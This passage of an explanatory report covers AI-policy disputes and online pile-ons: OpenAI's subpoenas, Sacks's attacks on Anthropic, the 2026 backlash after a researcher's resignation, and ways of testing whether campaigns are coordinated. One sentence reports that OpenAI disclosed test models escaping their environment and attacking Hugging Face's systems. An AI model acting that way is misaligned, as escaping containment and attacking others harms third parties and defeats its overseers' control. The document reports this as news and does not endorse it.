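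Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the subpoenaed groups, wrote that Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and that three other groups OpenAI subpoenaed had filed no brief in the case. They had all campaigned against the restructuring. Page thought that OpenAI was either fishing for information or deliberately intimidating people. In *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Landymore cites an NBC News count of at least seven subpoenaed nonprofits.

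Some of OpenAI's suspicions were wrong and could easily have been checked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI suspected a link to Musk because the chair of one group lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the LLC had named it after the street, formerly called Tesla Street.

Kwon had slightly better support for his claim that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had appeared suddenly after Musk sued. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, replied that it was 19 months old, but that puts its founding in about March 2024, just after Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon had the timing roughly right. The timing still wasn't evidence that Musk funded the group. His lawsuit drew wide attention to the restructuring, and some people who heard about it would naturally have wanted to campaign against it.

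Kwon also said that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards, but this is disputed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had joined a framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice, which OpenAI had signed. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements. OpenAI could make that request without opposing the bill by name, but the request went beyond harmonisation.

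The strongest public criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI but still thought the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Toner, who had left the board two years earlier, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned its "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in policy.

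The subpoenas hurt OpenAI mainly by damaging its reputation. Kwon himself said that most of the company's questions remained unanswered. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz describes as no friend to safety advocates, told Kwon that the published list contradicted his defence. Mowshowitz wrote that a prompt apology from Altman would have roughly halved his concern. The damage did not stop OpenAI from completing its restructuring later that month.

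The backlash against OpenAI was itself a pile-on, and some of it was careless. One critic called the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, a career bully. The journalist Timothy Lee accused OpenAI of "scorched-earth" tactics, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who did not generally defend the industry, called extremely hyperbolic. The narrow charge about the seventh request held up best because anyone could read the request.

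### Sacks against Anthropic

Four days after Calvin's thread, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, criticized Anthropic on X. He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, which argued that AI systems are "more akin to something grown than something made" and that the people who build them don't fully understand them. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies bend the rules of their industry to suit themselves. He also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

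Other prominent people joined the dispute. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, shared one of Sacks's posts and attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was angry about its lost influence. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had a stake in it. Sacks then accused Hoffman of funding "dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk, who owned a rival AI company, endorsed Sacks in one word. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) covers the exchange up to Dario Amodei's statement disputing "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic.

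Sacks combined a claim about motives with a claim about effects. If he meant that Anthropic's fear was fake, the evidence is against him. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025), who had covered companies for years, judged that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a safety commentator who agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincerely worried. Shapira has little reason to vouch for them, since he thinks the company is among the worst offenders in the industry.

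Whether the rules would help Anthropic is harder to settle. The company can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still profit from saying so. Axios' *AI+* (2026) observes that portraying AI as dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money. Anthropic was also the only major AI lab to back SB 53, and it repeatedly opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is poorly suited to holding back start-ups.

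Calling Anthropic "principally responsible" was an exaggeration, since it sponsored neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 and gave SB 1047 only qualified support, late in the process. Krishnan's complaint that the safety lobby was traditionally allied with the left is also doubtful. In *The devil you know*, Leicht describes safety advocates as perhaps the least left-aligned and most pro-technology of the tech right's opponents, which makes it puzzling that they attract so much of its anger.

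Sacks had a fair complaint about tone when he said that Anthropic had chosen to present itself as an enemy of the administration, since Amodei had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". The two sides' positions later moved closer. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, a new frontier model led officials to reconsider their view that fears about AI were overblown.

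### Andrew Ng's case against anti-AI messaging

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain and now runs a fund that builds AI companies, is a more careful critic than Sacks. Ng (2026), in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, begins by saying that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He criticises organisations that survey the public to find which messages will turn people against AI, and then spread those messages.

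Ng points to a large study by a British group that tested warnings about AI. Warnings of extinction largely failed, those about warfare and the environment were more effective, and those about job losses and harm to children motivated people to act. Ng expects a great many messages on these subjects. He takes all of these problems seriously but thinks that campaigners give one-sided accounts of them. In his view, data centres use resources very efficiently for the work they do, and some companies blame AI for layoffs that came from hiring too many people during the pandemic.

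Ng worries mainly that fear produces bad laws. He argues that oil companies spent years stoking fear of nuclear power, and that the resulting shift to dirtier energy led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. He thinks one state's bad AI law could do similar harm far beyond its borders, so he supports federal rules that would override state limits on AI development.

The nuclear comparison persuades only people who already think the warnings about AI are exaggerated, which is the point in dispute. It does show that excessive caution can kill people, and advocates who talk only about the dangers of going too fast ought to answer it. Testing messages is ordinary in politics, and companies do it too. A campaign that leads with child safety because warnings about extinction poll badly may still be telling the truth about child safety.

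Ng's test for honesty is a good one, though. As well as weighing an argument on its merits, he asks whether the people making it hold a consistent position or promote whatever concern will sway the public at the time. A group that cared about data centres' water use only when the issue polled well would fail, and so would an accelerationist who worried about small start-ups only when a safety bill was up for a vote. Ng doesn't name any organisation that fails the test.

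The argument over rhetoric became angrier in April 2026, when someone allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* records that people then began to argue about whose words were to blame.

### What the attackers could do

Most of these attacks centered on a charge of conflict of interest, which usually had some factual basis. Toner had ties to effective altruism, Hendrycks owned part of a safety company, and Encode sided with Musk in court. The attackers were wrong to treat these ties as proof of a plot.

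The critics differed far more in the power they had over their targets. Khosla could embarrass Toner, but the board reversed its decision because hundreds of employees threatened to quit. Toner had power too. She had just helped fire the head of OpenAI, the world's most famous AI company, and the public was entitled to question her closely about it. The venture capitalists who fought SB 1047 had money and large audiences, but they still had to persuade the governor to veto the bill.

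Sacks spoke for an administration that both regulates AI companies and buys from them. He denied targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. Even so, a company has to take an insult from a presidential adviser more seriously than one from a stranger. Anthropic at least had lawyers, lobbyists and billions of dollars to respond with.

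Encode and the Midas Project had nothing like those resources, and OpenAI could use the courts. People can ignore rude posts, but they need a lawyer to answer a subpoena, even if the suspicion behind it is baseless. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". Instead, OpenAI demanded every document he had about its restructuring. After news of the subpoena spread, insurance brokers refused to cover his organisation.

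## The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026. He had spent three years helping to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for a few months at most, at Anthropic. By the following Monday, President Trump was calling fears like his a hoax.

### The thread

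Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The newsletter Obsolete remarked that none of this was news to insiders. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build machines this capable.

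Within two days, three safety researchers still at Anthropic had backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that "Jacob is correct". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

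These replies make it hard to argue that Coxon invented the fear he described, though he may have exaggerated how widely people share it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a substantial group at the leading labs agrees with Coxon, but isn't sure it is a majority. Lambert thinks human extinction from AI is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he still believes Coxon acted sincerely.

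An obvious conflict-of-interest charge was that frightening posts make AI look powerful, which could help Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Coxon replied the next day that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He had quit two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

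### Why this one spread

Coxon's resignation post reached far more people than earlier posts about resigning over safety. It had drawn 173 million views by 25 September, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about a million in two days for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

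Lambert thinks the public was more receptive to warnings about AI by September than it had been to earlier ones. Opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, had become a majority view around February and March 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. More than 1,300 people eventually signed it.

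Chance may have helped too. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's view count is no evidence that he was more right than Leike, nor is the popularity of the posts against him evidence that they were right.

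Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left of the Senate, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to pace the most advanced work.

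### From a podcast to the White House

The backlash began almost at once, and Coxon himself was among its early targets. Lambert describes several factions in AI "scapegoating him individually", using data about his account and details of his personal life. Some of the press joined in more gently. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* mocked his "loud prophecy of doom" but also said he didn't stand to profit from it.

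The claim that the alarm was a plot reached a larger audience through *All-In*, a podcast hosted by four technology investors, including David Sacks. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the hosts spent much of an episode on 11 September presenting the alarm as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. They suggested it was a "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the coming elections and to the threat that open-source AI posed to the big labs.

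On Monday 14 September, Trump took up the theme in a series of posts on Truth Social. "The claim that 'AI is going to take over the World' is a Hoax," he wrote, according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). He compared the claim to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026) adds in *I am the Hoax Buster* that he spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against America and his own legacy. The same day he phoned the *All-In* hosts' conference in Los Angeles, where Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, paused an on-stage interview to take the call. Trump told the crowd over the speaker that the robots would not take over.

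Around the same time, a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House reposted it. Scribner reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had described a meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

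"Americanism, not effective altruism" is a personal attack on people's loyalty, with no claim that anyone could check. Calling the story a "hoax" is a checkable claim, because it means that somebody knows it is false. Hubinger, Marks and Benton had just said publicly, under their own names and while still working for Anthropic, that they believed the story. Trump could have said they were mistaken, as Lambert did, which would have been a reasonable position to argue about.

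Trump's administration had taken the danger more seriously a few months earlier. In May, the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried officials enough that they considered checking the most advanced models before release. Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that AI moves too fast for such a long delay and that China would catch up.

Sacks had since left his White House post, but he co-chaired the president's science council, whose members included Marc Andreessen and another *All-In* host, David Friedberg. When Axios asked about the podcast's influence, the White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that Trump listened to a variety of experts, and that talking to technology leaders instead of "castigating them" had widened America's lead. Governments need to talk to the people who build AI, but the podcast's hosts could put the idea of a manufactured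 panic directly to the president, which very few of Coxon's other critics could do.

### What Johnston counted

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) asks whether the attacks were honest scepticism about a well-funded movement or a coordinated campaign connected to the industry, its super PACs and the White House. Johnston was not a neutral observer, since he founded the Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed.

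Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each appeared. All nine had been around for a long time, but they spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay also contributed, and probably explains the sudden interest in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This table shows four of the nine lines of attack.

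| Line of attack | A typical claim | Kind of criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism is a "doomer cult" | AI safety comes from a dystopian ideology | Personal attack |
| AI safety belongs to the "woke left" | The warnings serve a left-wing or globalist agenda | Personal attack |
| METR is not a neutral judge | Its experts are partisans who want to oversee the technology | Mostly personal attack and conflict-of-interest charge |
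| Existing liability law is enough | Courts can already make AI companies pay for harm, so new rules are unnecessary | Substantive criticism |

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, published on 21 September 2026, makes the argument about METR at length. It compares the growth of AI safety groups to that of what it calls the censorship industry, meaning the researchers and officials who worked against disinformation on social media, and notes that some people have moved from one field to the other. It also raises METR's links to government-funded research. A few people changing fields doesn't make evaluating AI models the same as removing posts, but people who dislike unelected experts overseeing speech could reasonably ask who would choose the experts overseeing AI.

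The liability argument deserved more attention than it got amid the talk of cults. Courts make manufacturers pay for the harm that many dangerous products cause, and the prospect of paying makes manufacturers careful. This works less well as the possible disaster gets bigger, because a company that expects to go bankrupt after killing ten thousand people has no further financial reason to avoid killing ten million.

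Johnston also found accounts that accused AI safety advocates of running a "bought-and-paid-for" influence campaign or of trying to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, which is hard to reconcile with other critics' claim that the companies wanted regulations because they would benefit.

According to Johnston, an overlapping web of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives produced and boosted a large part of the backlash. He names these:

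- The super PAC Leading the Future.
- Innovation Council Action, a political group with Sacks's blessing. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that it planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections.
- Alliance for the Future, which campaigns against regulation and doesn't reveal its donors.
- Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, which funds some of this political work.
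- The White House and the *All-In* podcast.

He adds a handful of commentators whose links to the industry are uncertain. Others who posted heavily had no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype, so anyone planning a campaign for the AI industry would be unlikely to recruit them.

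Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He mainly argues that the charge of running a paid campaign applies to the accusers as much as to their targets. The ties he lists are good evidence that interested parties joined in and amplified one another. But he chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his count doesn't measure their share of the whole backlash. His claim that some tabloid stories look planted is only a suspicion.

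### Did someone organise Coxon's warning?

The critics' best evidence concerns publicity. On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY, a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said that he wasn't working with any third-party organisation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, reproduces the publication's summary, which attributes the claim about the bookings to unnamed "familiar sources". One of them, described as having direct knowledge, said DEY had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another well-known advocate, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

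If the sources are right, how to judge Coxon's denial depends on when DEY became involved. If the firm helped plan the thread, the denial was false, and he misled people about something they had good reason to ask. If it stepped in after the post had spread, the denial may have been true when he made it, and hiring professionals to deal with many reporters was sensible, but he should then have corrected the record. The summary doesn't include when the firm first spoke to him, who paid it, or any document that would settle whether he or the sources are right.

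The claim about Soares would be harder to explain away, because a firm can't schedule interviews around an announcement it doesn't know is coming. But the firm could have known without organising anything. Lambert says that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, so the thread was not spontaneous. He also suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the word. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a well-known forecast of AI catastrophe, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, since nobody involved seems to have known how widely the post would spread.

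Pirate Wires is right that the public has an interest in knowing who is behind a message that may change the law. The same interest applies to Leading the Future and to whoever funds Alliance for the Future. But even if DEY arranged all of Coxon's interviews, Hubinger would still have said that Coxon was correct.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026), who has worked for decades on building human-level AI, disputes the popular story that Coxon was a programmer who suddenly took fright at his own work. In 2021, before he worked on large language models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. Goertzel also mentions a scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, relying on another organisation's reading of the foundation's filings, and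 admits that the exact figure is "online gossip". He adds that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service, has long advised people to take jobs at AI labs and change them from within. He concludes that Coxon arrived with his beliefs already formed and chose when to go public, with a network ready to help.

If Goertzel is right about the dates, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence of danger than it seemed, since someone who was already frightened when he joined might well have left frightened whatever he saw there. But Nolan's account of the thread doesn't describe a change of mind, so the misleading story may have come more from the coverage than from Coxon. Goertzel accepts that Coxon was a capable researcher and that his fear seems heartfelt.

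The "playbook" is the weakest part of the argument. Changing a company from within requires staying there, and Coxon left. If effective altruists had a dependable method for making a resignation go viral, Sharma's, seven months earlier, would probably have reached more than about a million people in its first two days. Coxon may well have chosen his timing carefully, as most people would before making the most public statement of their lives, but he couldn't ensure that it would get 173 million views.

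The *Stanford Review*, a student publication, made the broadest accusation on 29 October. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges that effective altruists in Silicon Valley made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and that they exploited the Hugging Face incident, the July letter and Coxon's resignation in turn.

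According to the investigation, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. He was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. Another Guidelight leader, Steven Adler, gave money to a political committee whose funding traces back mostly to Anthropic. The investigation also notes that two congressmen introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and that Anthropic ranks first or second among each congressman's campaign contributors.

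These ties are worth knowing about, and readers can check many of them in public records. They show that people with a long history in effective altruism helped to organise an open letter. Open letters usually come about this way, and the two nonprofits' involvement was no secret. None of this shows that more than 1,300 employees signed something they didn't believe. One of the two bills was an amended version of an existing proposal, so its author could have had it ready without being part of a plot. Some of the links are also weak. The article counts Adler's time at the Roots of Progress Institute as an effective altruist tie, but the institute exists to promote technological progress, which makes it an unlikely place to plan a slowdown.

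Both sides use the word "coordinated" too loosely. The critics of AI safety in Johnston's investigation share funders, a podcast and a president, while the advocates in Wang's share funders, a forum and some former employers. Both networks pass messages around and try to make the most of events. Neither investigation shows an organiser telling seemingly independent people what to post, which would be the clearest sign of a coordinated campaign.

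### What had changed by December

The backlash didn't stop people from paying attention to AI. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that the salience of AI, or how much it is on people's minds, rose more in one week after the resignation than in the whole past year. Salience doesn't measure which side people take, and one week's polling can't separate the effect of Coxon's thread from that of Trump's posts or other news. The best guess about which side they took comes from older surveys, such as a Reuters/Ipsos poll from before the thread in which 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. Someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills without thinking about extinction, but that person is unlikely to defend the industry.

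The industry's political groups did badly that autumn. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported on 16 October that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of money. In November, the AI super PACs lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina. Coxon probably had little to do with this, since voters had turned against data centres months before he resigned.

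The administration's actions were milder than its memes. By mid-October a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting and commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It assigned Emil Michael, who a month earlier had been on television calling the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. AI safety advocates had been asking for incident reporting, which California's SB 53 already required of some developers.

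Coxon said he was leaving the AI industry. He told *Time* that he hoped to explain to the public what the next few years might look like, as Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project does. That would make him a professional advocate, and questions about funding would be fairer than they were when he was an employee giving up his shares.

Some people inside the labs worried instead, according to Basu, that Americans would come to hear any warning about catastrophe as a statement against Trump. Cruz's alarm in the first 48 hours suggests that a Republican could still give such warnings in September. Amodei kept trying, and in November he outlined legislation for the leading labs. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. He had made the same charge against Anthropic more than a year before.

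## Checking whether a pile-on is coordinated

A target who suspects an organiser can check when the posts appeared, how they were worded, which links and images they share, how the accounts behaved before, who funds whom, and whether anyone has admitted to taking money. Each of these signs can also have innocent causes, so to judge whether someone organised the 3,000 replies to her chart, Dana has to ask how often the same sign would appear in a crowd that nobody organised.

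### Signs and their innocent causes

Timing is the easiest thing to check and usually the least informative. Paid posts appear together because the organiser sets a date, but sincere posts also appear together, because people read the same news and an amplifier reaches all its followers at once. A burst of posts is more suspicious when nothing seems to have prompted it. If thirty commentators who never discuss AI all attacked Dana's chart three weeks after she published it, with no repost or news story in between, she would have a reason to look further.

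Near-identical wording is better evidence, but people repeat slogans and copy posts they like. The word "doomer" appearing in ten posts isn't evidence of coordination. A long sentence that appears in all ten must have a common source, though that may just be the first post. Shared false claims are better evidence than shared accurate ones. Many people who check Dana's chart will independently find the eleven accidents she counted twice, but they are unlikely to invent the same false story about her.

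Varied wording doesn't rule out coordination, since language models can write one message in thousands of ways. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, describe a network of at least 686 X accounts that used language models to write natural-looking replies to real users in the voice of conservatives.

Thousands of people may share a popular article or image without coordinating, so a shared link is stronger evidence of coordination if it carries a tracking code. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, found over 8,000 posts whose shortened links passed through the same hidden address on the way to the page they promoted. The address recorded which creator and campaign had sent the reader, and many of the links ended in a tag naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. Most of the posts weren't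 about AI, but Model Republic concluded that over 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles that were, including defences of chip sales to China and attacks on "AI doomers".

Click tracking is routine online. Anyone who copies a link also copies its code, so copying wouldn't give each influencer a separate code. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Account histories can reveal sockpuppets, for example when dozens of new accounts take up the same cause in one week. But people also open accounts when a subject is in the news, and some delete old posts for privacy. An old account isn't necessarily genuine, because political operatives sometimes buy one with thousands of followers, wipe its history and rebrand it, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. X now displays where an account is based, which exposed some apparently American political accounts as foreign.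 But the location may be wrong if the user has a virtual private network (VPN) or the internet provider routes traffic through a proxy, according to Fortune (2025).

Odd account locations are stronger evidence of coordination when hundreds appear in one network. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang* identified over 400 apparent sockpuppets that took Nvidia's side on chip exports and attacked Anthropic, among others. They posed as ordinary people, including a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. X listed about 80% of them as American, but warned that nearly all of those locations might be inaccurate. Six accounts defended Huang in nearly the same words, and another posted the same reply three times in eight minutes. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had failed to find out who was behind them.

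Funding records can connect an organisation to its backers. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used federal election data to show that the super PAC Leading the Future had given $500,000 to Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. But the records are often incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports an allegation that two super PACs sent over 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies that had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. Even a complete record wouldn't show who chose the words, since funders look for people who already agree with them.

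An admission of payment is the strongest sign of coordination. The Brennan Center mentions influencers who acknowledged being hired to criticise a reporter. A documented offer is nearly as strong. Obsolete reports that Build American AI's campaign about the dangers of Chinese AI offered money to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers, and she wrote an article about it. Marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video. Still, someone who posts "waiting for my cheque" may be joking, and someone who took money for one campaign may have joined the next for free. One critic's admission also doesn't prove that anyone else in the pile-on was paid.

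### How software links accounts

Dana could compare a dozen posts by eye, but for 3,000 she would need software. The usual method is to build a similarity network. The researcher picks a behaviour that strangers rarely have in common, such as posting the same obscure links, and scores every pair of accounts on it. One simple score is the number of links that both accounts posted divided by the number that at least one of them posted. If two accounts each posted ten links and eight were the same, they posted twelve different links between them, and their score is 8/12, or about 0.67. Rare links usually count for more than popular ones.

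The software then draws a line between every pair of accounts that scores above a threshold and looks for clusters with many lines between them. A person should read the posts in each cluster before accusing anyone, because a fan club and a troll farm can form similar clusters.

Raising the threshold catches fewer enthusiasts but misses more careful operators. A group of 3,000 accounts has about 4.5 million pairs, so even if only one unrelated pair in 10,000 passes by chance, the map will contain about 450 false lines. The real error rate is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of who was organised. Researchers can test a method on accounts that a platform has already removed, but this only measures how well it finds operators who are bad at hiding.

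Technology companies have evidence that outsiders can't get. OpenAI, for example, can see what people ask its models to write. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. But OpenAI is a party to these debates, so confirmation from a second company would be useful.

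A network can be real and still achieve very little. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes six foreign networks that targeted the 2022 American midterm elections with 705,864 tweets. Of those, 592,333 (84%) got no likes.

### The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

In January 2026, conservative influencers on X began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to America's adversaries. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* quotes 12 accounts, each with between 16,000 and 1.8 million followers. Eleven of them posted within ten hours on 15 January, although the bill had attracted little attention since its introduction in December.

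President Trump had formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China the day before, so chip exports were in the news. That is an innocent explanation for the timing, but it doesn't explain why so many people who rarely discuss semiconductors got angry about the same obscure bill.

Some of the shared wording is weak evidence of coordination. Eight accounts mentioned winning or losing the "AI race", a common phrase in Washington, and seven said the bill would "strip" Trump of power. The exact phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners", which two accounts used, is stronger evidence. So is a typo that two accounts shared, "Al" with a lower-case L instead of "AI", which is hard to make without pasting text from somewhere. One account, "Not Jerome Powell", used the phrase and made the typo. Several accounts also made the same mistake of blaming the bill on Democrats, when a Republican,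 Brian Mast, had introduced it and every cosponsor was a Republican.

But the influencers could have copied one another without an organiser, since plagiarism is common on X. Brad Parscale wrote at 10:49 a.m. that Democrats were lying to House Republicans, and "Not Jerome Powell" used very similar words at 5:30 p.m. that day. The two posts with the typo were about three hours apart.

Six of the accounts also had documented or apparent ties to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers. Two of the six had posted about a film that the firm promoted and labelled those posts as paid partnerships. A journalist had also reported that, in an earlier campaign, Influenceable was paying influencers $1,000 or more per post, and supplying talking points, to attack a plan to stop people buying soda with food aid. This history makes it more plausible that the pile-on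 was a paid campaign, but it doesn't show that it was.

Model Republic concedes that the influencers may not have taken money, and that the talking points may just have spread through a close-knit community. It sent questions to Nvidia, which stood to lose billions in sales, to Influenceable, and to the nine accounts it could reach. None of them responded, but it asked on a Friday night, so their silence isn't much evidence. Laura Loomer, one of the 12, has strongly denied taking money for her posts in general.

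At least some of the influencers most likely worked from a shared text. Payment is plausible but unproved. Techdirt's headline, *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations*, went too far, because the posts shared phrases but were not identical. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April despite the attack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

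### The "John Doomer" account

In June 2026, Johnston and Lorenz reported on two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, and "John Doomer" spoke as one of them. According to Obsolete, the two journalists connected both accounts to Build American AI.

Two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's house, the John Doomer account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". It also predicted an AI apocalypse within 12 months and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' ventilation.

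The dryer lint sounds like parody, and people are entitled to parody AI safety advocates. But figures associated with Leading the Future had blamed this kind of language for the attack on Altman. If people working for the same network were also writing posts in that language, they were manufacturing evidence against their opponents.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns against big technology companies, reports that almost everyone who amplified the network was affiliated with Leading the Future, including Leading the Future's leader, Josh Vlasto, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. When only a few political colleagues repost an obscure account, they may well know who runs it. They may also just have found it funny, and reposting a joke from one account doesn't mean they endorse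 a rifle posted by another.

Evidence of amplification can't show who wrote the posts or who paid for them. In its headline, the Tech Oversight Project accuses Leading the Future of "funding" the calls for violence, but in the article it describes the accounts as "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. The second claim is much weaker and fits the evidence better.

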